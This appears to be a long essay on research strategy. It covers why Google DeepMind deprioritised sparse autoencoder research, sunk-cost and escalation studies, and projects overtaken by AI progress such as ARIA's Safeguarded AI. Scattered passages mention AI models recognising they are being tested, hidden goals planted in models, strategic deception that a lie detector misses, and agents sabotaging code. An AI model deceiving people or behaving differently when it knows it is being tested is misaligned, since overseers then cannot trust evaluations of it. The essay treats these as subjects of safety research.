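Smith and colleagues worried more about how few successes SAEs had than about any single failure. They didn't treat one failure as strong evidence, because researchers still didn't know which tasks suited SAEs. But they thought that if SAEs were a great advance, it shouldn't have been so hard to find practical tasks where SAEs beat good baselines. Most of the clear successes came from niche or artificial tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns used to search text).

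A rough calculation shows how several weak results can add up. Suppose the team had started with a 50% chance that SAEs were a major advance, and expected them to beat the baselines on 60% of sensible tasks if they were and 15% if they weren't. One failure to beat the baselines would lower the 50% to 32%, and four independent failures would lower it to about 5%.

The failures weren't fully independent, though. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who worked on the harmful-intent test, helped write the paper on 113 datasets, which also used the Gemma Scope SAEs. Conmy worked on both the harmful-intent test and the unlearning project. If the four failures counted as only two, the chance would be 18%, which would still be a large drop.

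The team also considered how much work the field had put into SAEs. That much work made most sense if SAEs might transform interpretability, and a tool that was occasionally useful didn't justify it. The team therefore made fundamental SAE research a lower priority and turned to other questions, such as how models change during fine-tuning and how models that reason at length work.

The team said that fundamental problems were extremely hard to tell from fixable ones, and it did not claim that the approach was a dead end. It said it might return to SAEs if it found an important and tractable question or if somebody made significant progress on their main flaws. It advised researchers who continued working on SAEs to spend less effort on reconstruction scores and more on understanding why SAEs failed at practical tasks.

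### What the scores had been measuring

Later work gave more reason to distrust the old scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from features they had chosen, so they could count how many the SAEs recovered. The SAEs accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 9% of the true features.

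The revised version of the paper limits this result to three of the four designs tested, which recovered 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, did much better. In a further test with related features, where a perfect match would score 1, TopK scored between 0.64 and 0.83 and the others between 0.31 and 0.50. Matryoshka SAEs, which the DeepMind team had singled out as promising in 2025, scored lowest.

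Korznikov and colleagues then tested SAEs on real language models, keeping some parts of each SAE at or near their random starting values. If such an SAE gets nearly the same score as a fully trained one, the score is poor evidence that training has found real features.

| Measure, on Gemma 2 2B | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
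| How well a description of a latent predicts when it is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of a probe using one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

TopK's advantage on artificial data didn't carry over, since its partly random versions also stayed competitive on real activations.

The paper's claim that the random versions "match" the trained ones is a little too strong. Across several models and layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on changing facts. So SAEs do learn something from training, but a high score alone doesn't show how much. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The artificial data in the main test also lacked the correlations between features that real models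 have.

### Looking back at the decision

In its December 2025 explanation, Google DeepMind's team said it had made "significant tactical errors". It thought it would have progressed much faster if it had measured SAEs on proxy tasks instead of by reconstruction and sparsity. It also doubted that, without such tasks, it could have decided to scale back with any confidence.

An earlier test might not have settled the matter, because in early 2024 the team could have blamed a bad result on immature SAEs and waited for better ones. But Kantamneni and colleagues later compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement in probing under standard conditions. A team that had repeated one practical test with each new design could have noticed during 2024 that better reconstruction wasn't making SAEs more useful.

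The team kept SAEs as a tool for unsupervised discovery, which means finding things in a model that nobody was looking for. Researchers had used SAEs to discover that models represent whether they recognise a person or thing, and to extract a hidden goal that colleagues had trained into a model. A closely related tool had shown that a model was planning ahead.

The team thinks that researchers who already know what they are looking for usually do better by building a dataset of examples than by using SAEs. For instance, Anthropic's best method for making Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of being tested used a steering pattern taken from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The team admits it would have expected SAEs to help with this. There are exceptions. In one study, SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, although they did worse when all the data was in English.

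### Objections to the decision

One objection is that proxy tasks can mislead researchers as badly as reconstruction scores did. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that detects lies only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team recommends regularly looking for ways a proxy could differ from the real goal, testing on different data, and replacing the proxy if it stops tracking the goal.

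This objection also applies to the harmful-intent test. The dense probe learned from labelled examples of what it had to detect, while the SAE learned without labels. A supervised method should be hard to beat on such a task, so the result is little evidence of how well SAEs discover things nobody has labelled. But the team had predicted that SAEs would do better on unfamiliar prompts, and the test showed this prediction was wrong.

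Other researchers think that understanding neural networks needs more patience. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao argues that fully understanding a network would make it much easier to work out what is going on inside it. He points to recent progress in finding simpler and more faithful circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued more broadly that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how their theories would change the world.

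The DeepMind team accepts that complete reverse-engineering might work with more time, but considers it one bet among several. It also sees no sign that the reconstruction error of SAEs and similar tools will go away. Gao's examples of progress concern circuits, so SAEs could fail without making his larger goal impossible. The argument about Newton is a better reason to keep exploring than to keep using SAEs, because most of what researchers had said SAEs should make possible hadn't happened.

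*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, objects that pragmatic interpretability combines the goal of learning something true about how a model works with the different goal of improving a practical measure, such as a monitor's accuracy. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, but the field then compares the resulting methods with simpler ones that ignore the internals. The post warns that only methods that win this comparison may survive, even if others teach researchers more. It recommends that researchers commit either to understanding the model or to improving the measure.

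According to the DeepMind post, baselines are crucial for a project that offers a new method, while a project that offers an explanation mainly needs to make correct, nontrivial predictions. For example, researchers can test their understanding by trying to find a hidden goal that colleagues have planted in a model, though success can depend on clues in the training data that they wouldn't have in practice.

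The blog post is right that funders and reviewers may find a benchmark score easier to recognise than an insight. But judging SAEs only by how much they improve understanding wouldn't have made the case for them much stronger. In the main artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, where the true features were known, most SAE designs missed over 90% of those features.

### What has happened since

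The team kept releasing SAEs after scaling back its research on them. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* introduced SAEs and related tools for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, up to the 27-billion-parameter model. It says the team has made fundamental research on such tools a lower priority. Every SAE trained on a base model now has a version fine-tuned for the chat model, much as the 2025 experiments had suggested. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* says that the quality of other people's research with the first collection encouraged the team to publish another.

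Other groups still study SAEs, and some now use the practical tests that had counted against SAEs. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) evaluates its new SAEs on the 113 probing tasks collected by Kantamneni and colleagues. The DeepMind team had hoped for this in 2025, when it wrote that even a failed test would give researchers a way to measure later progress.

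SAEs have also had new successes, though these seem to depend heavily on the task. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAEs to match the same mathematical statement across different formal languages. SAE latents beat ordinary activations by 0.034, 0.141 and 0.303 points on three pairs of languages. On computer code, they gave little or no improvement and did worse than a simple text comparison in all seven programming languages tested. These results fit the team's prediction that SAEs would remain useful in some situations. They would justify reopening the main line of research only if similar gains appeared on safety tasks with equally strong baselines.

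## Why researchers hold on too long, or quit too soon

Google DeepMind's team blamed its slow progress with sparse autoencoders mainly on how it had measured them. But people sometimes carry on even when they can see that a project is failing. Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for putting more into a failing project because of what has already gone into it. They have studied it since the 1970s, mostly using hypothetical business decisions, and some of the best-known results look weaker now than they did at first.

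### Investing more after one's own bad decision

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play a finance officer at a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million, while others learned that a colleague had already chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results, which showed the chosen division either recovering or continuing to decline. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students gave the chosen division more if they had picked it themselves, especially when it had kept declining. The overall effect of having made the first choice was 0.49 standard deviations, which psychologists would call medium-sized.

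Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave the same task to 365 Polish speakers and found no escalation. Participants put more money into the division that was doing better. They had not been asked to explain their first choice in writing, as Staw's students had, which may have affected the result. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, followed the original procedure more closely with 400 people online and found partial support.

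| Average amount given to the earlier choice | Participant had made it | Somebody else had made it |
|---|---|---|
| It had gone well | $11.5 million | $9.0 million |
| It had gone badly | $8.4 million | $7.0 million |

Participants gave $1.4 million more to a failing division if they had picked it themselves, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. Even then, they gave it less than half the money. The gap was larger after a success, when nobody had anything to justify. Perhaps people who picked a division liked it more from the start, which would explain both gaps. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people invest to justify themselves. Dhanda and colleagues also tried and failed to reproduce a 2007 result that people persist partly to avoid regret.

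### Money already spent

Other researchers have tested whether past spending makes people continue, regardless of who decided on it. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) described an airline company that has spent $10 million on a plane that radar can't detect. When the project is 90% complete, a competitor starts selling one that is faster and more economical. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) would have spent the last 10% of the budget to finish the plane. In another version, the company had spent nothing, and an employee suggested using its last $1 million to build such a plane. Only 10 of 60 students (17%) agreed.

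The difference is large, but the two versions differ in more than the sunk cost. In the first, $1 million completes a $10 million plane, while in the second it buys a $1 million plane. Arkes and Blumer noticed this problem and tried a version with a new $10 million plane. Again 10 of 60 agreed to spend the money, but the amount was now ten times as large. No version offered a $10 million plane for $1 million without the earlier spending, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the low cost of finishing.

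One of their other experiments has a similar weakness. They asked students to imagine having paid for two ski trips on the same weekend, and 33 of 61 chose the $100 trip over a $50 trip they expected to enjoy more. But when other students imagined having won both trips for free, 44 of 86 also chose the $100 one. These students had no sunk cost, so they may have taken the higher price as a sign of quality. A cleaner test used two identical frozen dinners, bought for $3 and $5, one of which had to be thrown away. Most students had no preference, but 21 of 89 would eat the $5 dinner and only two the $3 one. So some people count past spending when nothing else differs, though fewer than a quarter did here.

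*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 100 results from earlier studies. For decisions about whether to continue a project, the average effect was 0.44 standard deviations. This means a randomly chosen person with a sunk cost would be more inclined to continue than one without about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if sunk costs had no effect. The results varied a lot. In a computer game where players paid to sail to islands and dig for treasure, most ignored the cost of the voyage. Białek and colleagues mention an experiment in which the same people showed the sunk-cost effect in hypothetical scenarios and the reverse effect when they had to act.

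These studies are an imperfect guide to researchers. Most participants were students, and Roth and colleagues found only three samples of non-students who were familiar with economic decisions. The effect seemed smaller outside student samples, but this may be due to chance. Researchers also invest mostly time. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, tested 821 Americans and found support for an earlier result that sunk time affects people less than sunk money. But Roth and colleagues found a stronger effect when more time passed between the first investment and the decision to continue. A modest effect on researchers seems likely, but persistence alone isn't evidence of irrationality.

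### Why people hold on

Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) compared the many explanations researchers had proposed for escalation in a meta-analysis, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, and noted that few others had done so systematically. Keeping the explanations separate is useful because a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

Arkes and Blumer drew on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. In this account, each further loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose the pain of losing x months is √x. A researcher who has lost nine months is at a pain level of 3. Losing another seven would bring the total to 16 months and the pain to 4, an increase of 1. For someone who had lost nothing, losing seven months would raise the pain from 0 to about 2.6. So the researcher with the failed project is more willing to gamble another seven months on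 it.

People also dislike looking wasteful, even to themselves. Arkes and Blumer asked students whether a printing company should pay $10,000 for a bankrupt competitor's press that was 50% faster than its own. 77% said yes when the company had just bought delivery trucks, compared with 53% when it had just bought a new press. Similarly, a team that has just written its own evaluation code might refuse to switch to a better public version.

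Optimism is harder to correct for. Students who imagined having already spent most of the money gave the plane a 41% chance of financial success on average, compared with 34% for those who hadn't. Arkes and Blumer couldn't tell whether this optimism led people to continue or followed from the decision. Either way, leaving past months out of the calculation isn't enough if those months have already raised the estimate of p. Suppose the pair with the lie-detecting probe estimate its chance of success at 27% when they should estimate 20%. Continuing then seems to be worth 22 points instead of 15, so they wrongly prefer it to the new project, which is worth 20.

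For *Sunk-Cost Bias and Knowing When to Terminate a Research Project*, Perignat and Fleming (2022) interviewed 19 experienced scientists, 11 from drug companies and 8 from universities, and reputation came up repeatedly. One academic said scientists would be tempted to "throw good money after bad" in the years before tenure, when they have to turn ideas into publications. An industry scientist described a project that lasted an extra year because a powerful physician was attached to it. Another academic admitted that researchers think their ideas are brilliant and blame failures on their students. The interviews show which motives scientists recognise, but not how often these motives keep a bad project going.

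Finally, a project can seem nearly finished. *If at Third You Don't Succeed* (Zatz, 2004), an editorial in a biology journal, describes the feeling that only one hurdle remains and the rest will be easy. It adds that people see themselves as the heroes of their own stories, so setbacks can make them more confident of a last-minute rescue. It helps to check whether the estimated time remaining is shrinking, as described earlier.

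### When holding on makes sense

Past spending shouldn't affect the decision, as Heath (1995) explains, but what it produced sometimes should.

Suppose a team is four months into a six-month project that will certainly produce a result worth 20 points. It then thinks of a project that would certainly produce 30 points in six months. Over its full length, the new project yields 5 points per month, against 3.3 for the old one. But the old project needs only two more months, so finishing it yields 10 points per month, and the team should do that before starting the new one. If the idea had come after one month, the old project would have yielded only 4 points per month over its remaining five months, and the team should have switched. An outside observer could easily mistake the decision to finish for the sunk-cost fallacy.

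Time already spent can also carry information. Arkes and Blumer mention an argument by Northcraft and Wolf that someone who has waited a long time for a bus may be right to keep waiting. Suppose a bus comes every 20 minutes, you arrive at a random moment, and there is a 10% chance that the service isn't running today. After 15 minutes, the chance that it isn't running has risen to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25) ≈ 31%

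A project with a known list of remaining steps is a bit like a scheduled bus that may not be running, but will arrive within five minutes if it is. The basic model of feasibility has no timetable, so waiting without success only lowers the estimated chance that the project is feasible.

A reputation for finishing projects can be valuable too, since funders and colleagues may hesitate to rely on someone who often drops them. But the benefit goes mainly to the researcher. A fellow may be right to finish a minor paper for her career even if the field would gain more from her next idea, and she should be clear about whether she is weighing the benefit to her career or to the field.

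To separate good reasons for continuing from the sunk-cost fallacy, the team can ask what stopping would change and accept only answers an outsider could check.

| Reason for continuing | What changes if they stop? | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| "We only need two more months" | A result that is close won't arrive | Count the two months, after someone else has checked the estimate |
| "We know which layers to read now" | Nobody will use that knowledge, unless it helps another project | Let it raise p |
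| "Our funder will trust us less" | The next grant may be harder to get | Estimate the loss, or ask the funder |
| "We've put ten months into this" | Nothing, since the months are gone either way | Leave it out |
| "Stopping would make it all a waste" | Nothing | Leave it out |

When researchers ask themselves whether they would start the project today, they should imagine starting with the dataset, code and results they already have. The question can mislead them if they imagine starting from nothing.

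### What helps people let go

The evidence is poor for Perignat and Fleming's claim that awareness of sunk-cost bias is an antidote to scientific optimism. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to economics students who had studied sunk costs that semester, and 33% chose the $100 trip. Among psychology students, 32% of those who had taken an economics course chose it, compared with 36% of those who hadn't. Roth and colleagues didn't find a significant benefit from economic training either.

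Changing who decides seems more promising. In *Banking on Commitment*, McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) found that banks reduced escalation in commercial lending by monitoring lenders more closely and by replacing the person in charge. But some lenders avoided downgrading a borrower's risk rating when a downgrade would bring intervention, and then committed more to that borrower. A research group could cause the same problem by reviewing only the projects whose leaders report trouble. Reviewing every project on a set date, with someone else measuring the results, gives leaders less reason to hide bad news.

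A new decision-maker may not help much. In the replication by Dhanda and colleagues, people who hadn't made the first choice gave the failing division only $1.4 million less out of $20 million. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists a 2022 study of whether changing responsibility reduces escalation and records the outcome as mixed. A newcomer also knows less about the project, so it seems better to have the newcomer question the team than replace it.

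Software can take over part of the decision. *Beating Irrationality* (2011) reports that people in a real market showed a smaller sunk-cost effect when they delegated to an IT system. Deciding whether to end a research project takes too much judgement to delegate entirely, but a script could run the final comparison on the agreed date and send the result to the outside reader.

People are also less likely to keep investing in a failing project when they can see the opportunity cost, according to research cited by Roth and colleagues, so it helps to keep the next-best project in view. Zatz suggests keeping a list of about five projects in mind, working on the best two or three, and regularly reordering the list. He also suggests describing a dropped project as paused, which lets people stop without admitting that they have quit. This works if they do move on to something else.

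Some drug companies reward scientists who end projects. One of Perignat and Fleming's interviewees had worked for a company that gave awards to people who showed "with very clear data" that something wasn't worth pursuing. Without the requirement for clear data, the reward would encourage people to drop good projects too. Rewarding the quality of the evidence also means that a team doesn't miss out if its careful test supports continuing the project.

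For researchers without such a system, Zatz offers two rules of thumb:

- If you are running an experiment that makes sense only because of the project's history, and it isn't the first or second of its kind, look for a way out.
- If three people you admire and trust advise you to quit, then quit.

The first is useful because it concerns the work rather than anyone's feelings about it. The second depends on the three people having different information, since three colleagues who have all read the same discouraging paper can tell you little more than one of them could.

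### Quitting too soon

Zatz says that many scientists remember more times when they regretted staying with a project too long than times when they regretted leaving too early. These memories are biased, though, because a good project that someone abandons leaves little evidence that it was good.

*Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations*, an anonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a community can become too fond of quitting. It starts from the warm response to the closure of the Center for Effective Aid Policy, a charity working in a field where results can take years. A project with a 20% chance of success can be worth continuing if success would matter enough, though it will probably look like a failure early on. The post expresses low certainty and lists AI safety among the fields where expertise and relationships develop slowly.

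In a reply, a commenter familiar with AIM, the incubator behind the charity, disagreed. He thought that even there, people kept weak projects running too long. In a group of six new charities, he would expect more impact if the bottom two closed after two years and their staff and funding went to the top two. That 33% closure rate would be about double AIM's rate at the time. His reason was opportunity cost, since even a charity that might succeed can be a worse use of money than another.

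The original poster then pointed out that a funder can easily move money to a stronger project, but the founder of a closed charity may end up in a job that another talented person would have taken anyway. Stopping can therefore be worth more to the funder than to the founder. The same could happen in alignment research, where a grant-maker can fund another team next month, but a researcher with rare knowledge of one method may take a long time to become as useful elsewhere.

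Sunk costs can also make people stop too early. Roth and colleagues cite work by Heath and others in which people became less willing to continue once spending had passed their mental budget. If a six-month project runs out of time but needs one more week, and that week is clearly worthwhile, the six months already spent are irrelevant to whether it should continue. The team should still be suspicious if it has made the same argument before.

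Researchers also tend to overrate whichever new idea looks best. Suppose a researcher's current project is worth 20 points and she knows it. She has five new ideas, each also worth 20, but her estimates of them are typically off by 5 points in either direction. The one that looks best will appear to be worth almost 26 on average. She would switch, gain nothing, and lose the time spent learning a new topic. After a few weeks she would see the new project's faults as clearly as the old one's, and another idea would look better. She could protect herself by testing the new idea for a few days first, or by switching only if its lead is larger than such an error could explain.

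Timothy Simcoe, who worked on the study of internet standards, gives the opposite advice in Boston University's *When to admit failure*. He thinks optimism in research can be very harmful, and tells people to act as though time is scarce and ideas are plentiful. This is good advice when starting something new is quick, but a researcher who needs three months to learn a new area uses up a lot of that scarce time whenever she switches.

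Some of the successes in Perignat and Fleming's interviews came after long persistence. One academic held on to a project "way too long" and eventually got a beautiful paper out of it. Another set failed projects aside and sometimes gave them to new students, who might succeed within two weeks. We can't tell from these stories how often persistence works, because the scientists had less reason to mention projects that went nowhere. But the second academic's habit is easy to copy. A team that stores its code and notes where a newcomer can use them loses less when it stops too soon.

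Researchers can also look at how their last few projects ended. Someone who usually dropped projects for a more exciting idea, before running a decisive test, probably switches too readily. A rule to finish the next planned test before starting anything new would help her more than another warning about sunk costs.

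## Projects overtaken by new models, rival papers or a changed field

A team can choose sensibly, test its idea early and still finish with a result that nobody needs. Suppose the pair's lie-detecting probe passes every test after ten months. By then, a new judge model might catch the same lies by reading the conversation. Newer models might have stopped telling those lies, or might mislead people with carefully chosen truths that the probe can't detect. Every detector might score 99% on the pair's test, so the test can't show which is best. Another group might have published a similar probe in March. Or developers might have concluded that AI agents sabotaging code are a more urgent problem.

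All of this lowers V, the value of success, without making the probe worse. The team can estimate the loss by asking how long people would wait for the same ability without the project. If the team needs D months and general-purpose models will provide the ability after T months, the project gives people a head start of T − D months. When D is 12 and T is 36, the head start is 24 months. If T falls to 18, the head start is only 6 months, so halving T removes three quarters of the benefit.

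### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) cancelled an £18 million grant for this reason. The grant was part of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in 2024. ARIA originally planned to keep powerful AI in a secure facility and use it to produce narrower AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, for jobs such as balancing an energy grid. Some teams would build languages and software for writing mathematical models and proofs. A machine-learning group would develop AI that could use these tools, and other teams would apply the results in industry.

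In June 2025, ARIA invited proposals for the second phase of the machine-learning work. In the call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA offered the whole £18 million to one non-profit organisation, which would do the research from early 2026 to the end of 2027. Proposals were due by 1 October, but ARIA never chose a winner.

The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained why in an interview published that November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had also exceeded expectations. He was reacting to a trend across four or five models, which is better evidence than one surprising release. He now expected general models to acquire many of the required capabilities soon without ARIA's help, so a dedicated team seemed much less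 valuable.

Dalrymple hadn't thought of cancelling the selection so close to the deadline. He mentioned to two colleagues that ARIA would probably fund nobody, and the agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. By treating stopping as a real option, the technology officer did the job of the quitting coach that Duke recommends.

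ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. Dalrymple argued that better models would make the tools more valuable, even though they made the machine-learning group less valuable. A proof checker can verify an AI's proof regardless of how the AI found it, so a more capable model can prove more with the same checker. He also hoped AI companies would train their models on the tools, which ARIA planned to release as open source.

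Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, gives a second reason for the change. The original plan depended on countries agreeing that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified "gatekeeper" systems, and timely agreement had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by having many AI agents write software and other designs that come with machine-checked proofs, starting with cybersecurity.

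ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for industrial applications such as energy grids. That round was meant to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than a general chatbot. According to the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. So the programme lost part of its purpose because both the threat and what models could do had changed. Projects that ARIA had funded in the first round continued to their planned end.

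By late 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code in Android phones. It was still accepting proposals until 31 October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Dalrymple had handed over to Nora Ammann and become an adviser. The programme ends in December 2027.

It is too early to say whether the new plan will work, but the decision to cancel looks sound. ARIA stopped before committing the money, and had a better use for it. The cancellation did waste some money and effort. The programme's funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, says an earlier phase paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. Some of the evidence against the grant must already have existed when the call opened in June, since Dalrymple's surprises went back a year.

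A stronger objection is that ARIA wanted more than capabilities. It required the winner to have excellent security and a board committed to serving humanity, which general models from AI companies don't provide. Dalrymple's argument about capabilities doesn't address this, although Ammann's doubts about international agreement make it less likely that such an organisation could have had the influence ARIA hoped for.

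New models could overtake the cybersecurity work too. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, a summary of an Ars Technica report, describes a four-week project in which AI agents proved security properties of parts of the Signal messaging protocol. ARIA responds to this risk by repeatedly changing the targets. Under its new call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), teams work in eight-week cycles, so a 15-month project has room for about eight. In each cycle, a team builds and verifies a system for six weeks, an independent team spends a week trying to break it, and the original team uses the last week to choose a new target that reflects what AI can then do.

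### How long a measurement stays useful

Tests of what AI can do go out of date especially fast. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025 with 50 very hard maths problems, and the best model scored about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% about 14 months later and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning the best models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart.

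The two scores come from slightly different tests. In June 2026, Epoch published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected set of 43 problems, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Such errors matter more as scores rise. If 5% of a test's official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%, and a team could spend months studying a weakness the model doesn't have.

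METR's tests reached their limit in a different way. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, the tests can give only a lower bound on its horizon.

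A safety team can still use a saturated test of a dangerous ability to show that a model has the ability, and can still run the test on smaller or older models. But the test can't show how much more dangerous the next model is. Tests of bad behaviour can also become uninformative when scores are near the minimum, as Anthropic's did when Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested.

Suppose a team spends a year building a benchmark, starting when the best model would score 5% on it. If the benchmark has Tier 4's lifespan, the team will have about two months to use it. A team should therefore test a small sample of tasks on the best current model and its predecessor before building the full benchmark. If the older model gets 20% right and the newer one 50%, the odds of a correct answer have risen from 0.25 to 1, a factor of four. If the odds rise by the same factor with each generation,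 the next two models will score 80% and 94%. In that case, the team should make the tasks harder now, or find a design whose difficulty it can increase later without starting again.

### Preparing for the next model

Researchers can ask at the start how the next generation of models would affect their result. ARIA included a good version of this question in its cancelled call. Applicants had to measure how well off-the-shelf tools already performed, then forecast how much their own work and general AI progress would each improve that performance over two years.

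Suppose existing tools solve 20% of a set of tasks, and a team expects to reach 80% in two years. The project adds 50 percentage points if general models alone would reach 30% by then, but only 10 if they would reach 70%. As a kill criterion, the team could decide to stop if a new model brings the expected gain below 15 points.

The behaviour a project studies might disappear from newer models before the project ends. Suppose a new generation arrives every four months, and the behaviour has a 70% chance of surviving each one. A four-month project then has a 70% chance of finishing while the behaviour still exists, but for a year-long project the chance falls to 0.7³, or about 34%. A team could respond by publishing a smaller result sooner, or by studying why the behaviour arises, since the explanation might apply to whatever replaces it.

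Once the team has a result, it should keep a small version of the key experiment and run it on each new model. The pair could do this overnight with 400 of their questions. They should include their positive control, because the probe may fail for a trivial reason, such as a new chat format that moves the word whose activations they read. They should also allow for noise, since a fall in the probe's lead from 5 points to 3 may be chance if each figure has a standard error of 1.

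How much a new model matters depends on the kind of finding.

| Kind of finding | Example | Effect of a new model |
|---|---|---|
| A rate in one model | A model lies in 12% of test conversations | The old figure becomes history |
| A method's advantage | A probe beats the judge model by 5 points | Either the probe or the judge may change, so measure both again |
| An explanation | A base model can backtrack but picks the wrong moments | It may still hold, but needs a new prediction and test |
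| A proof | The CCS objective doesn't single out truth | None, while the proof's assumptions hold |

Testing several models at the start also helps, but three models from one company may share training data and methods. A finding that holds in models from different developers, and in two successive generations, is more likely to last. If a result fails on the new model, the team should find out whether the behaviour has disappeared, the test has stopped working, or the behaviour has taken a new form. A new form may be a better reason to continue the project than the old one was.

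### When another group publishes first

Scientists say they have been "scooped" when another group publishes their result first. The best evidence on what happens next comes from structural biology, the field of the protein laboratories that Zhuo studied. Researchers must upload each structure to a public database before publishing, and the database hides it for some months. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used these records to find 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017. In each race, at least two teams had separately finished the same structure before they could see each other's work.

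Teams that were beaten to publication did worse than the winners, but not disastrously. The winners published 88% of their projects, and the losers published 2.6 percentage points fewer. Losing papers were about 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. They received 21% fewer citations over five years, or about 44% of the two papers' total. Nearly three quarters of the citation gap came from where the papers were published, since top journals rarely seemed to accept the losing papers.

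Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists what they would expect.

| | Biologists' estimate | Database records |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first, once the paper is submitted | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing anyway | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost | 59% | 21% |

The biologists' fears were exaggerated even when Hill and Stein looked only at records of projects most like the one in their question. Scientists at top universities won slightly more often, but adjusting for such differences between winners and losers barely changed the results.

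Scientists on losing teams also received 20% fewer citations for their later work over the next five years. The drop was 34% for early-career scientists and 16% for veterans. A new researcher may therefore have good reason to care more about a rival paper than her supervisor does.

Among papers that lost the race to publish, those that came out within a month of the winning paper had no citation penalty, while those that came out eight months after it had a penalty of about half. The slower teams may have differed in other ways, so the delay may not explain all of this.

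Teams that lost the race before finishing could still change their plans. They took 1.4 years longer from data collection to publication than teams that lost late. They added more structures, wrote more about what the protein does, and often used the winner's structure to complete their own. But the data excludes teams that gave up without uploading anything, so it can't show whether continuing was better than leaving.

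Alignment projects rarely overlap as completely as two attempts to find the structure of the same protein, where there is one correct answer. Two groups studying lie detection, for example, will probably choose different models, lies and baselines. A rival paper should end a project only if it answers the same question with evidence at least as good, and the team has nothing to add that would change a reader's mind. In that case, the team should give its data to the other group or publish it, then move on.

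If a team has nearly finished studying a lie-detection probe when a rival paper reports the same study on different models, the team's work has become a replication, and they should publish a short report quickly. If the rival paper omits an important test, such as a comparison in which lies and honest answers cover the same topics, the team can run that test on both probes, which would make the project an extension. If the two groups' results conflict, each should try its method on the other's data before either publishes an explanation.

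Comparing value per month helps the pair choose. Suppose a replication report would take one month and be worth 6 points, an extension would take six months and be worth 24, and an unrelated project would take six months and be worth 20. That is 6, 4 and 3.3 points per month, so the pair should write the report, then do the extension. The points should reflect what the field learns rather than citations, which measure credit, because an independent check of an important result can be valuable even if few people cite it.

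Fear of a rival is a poor reason to skip the checks. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025) summarises a companion study in which Hill and Stein found that biologists uploaded the most contested structures two months sooner than lower-priority ones, and that these structures were of significantly lower quality. Other scientists often improved the first results later, at a cost that Hill and Stein estimated at $2 billion to $6 billion since 1971.

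### Waiting for better models

If better models will soon make a project much less work, the team can postpone it. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, shows how much work waiting might save. ARIA says that verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or fewer than 350 lines per person per year. In a 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, ordinary language models wrote programs that provably met their specifications in 82% of tasks in the verification language Dafny, but only 27% in Lean, another verification language. The benchmark did not test them on whole operating systems. In the Signal project, people reviewed the work at key stages, and earlier proofs by the Signal Foundation made it faster.

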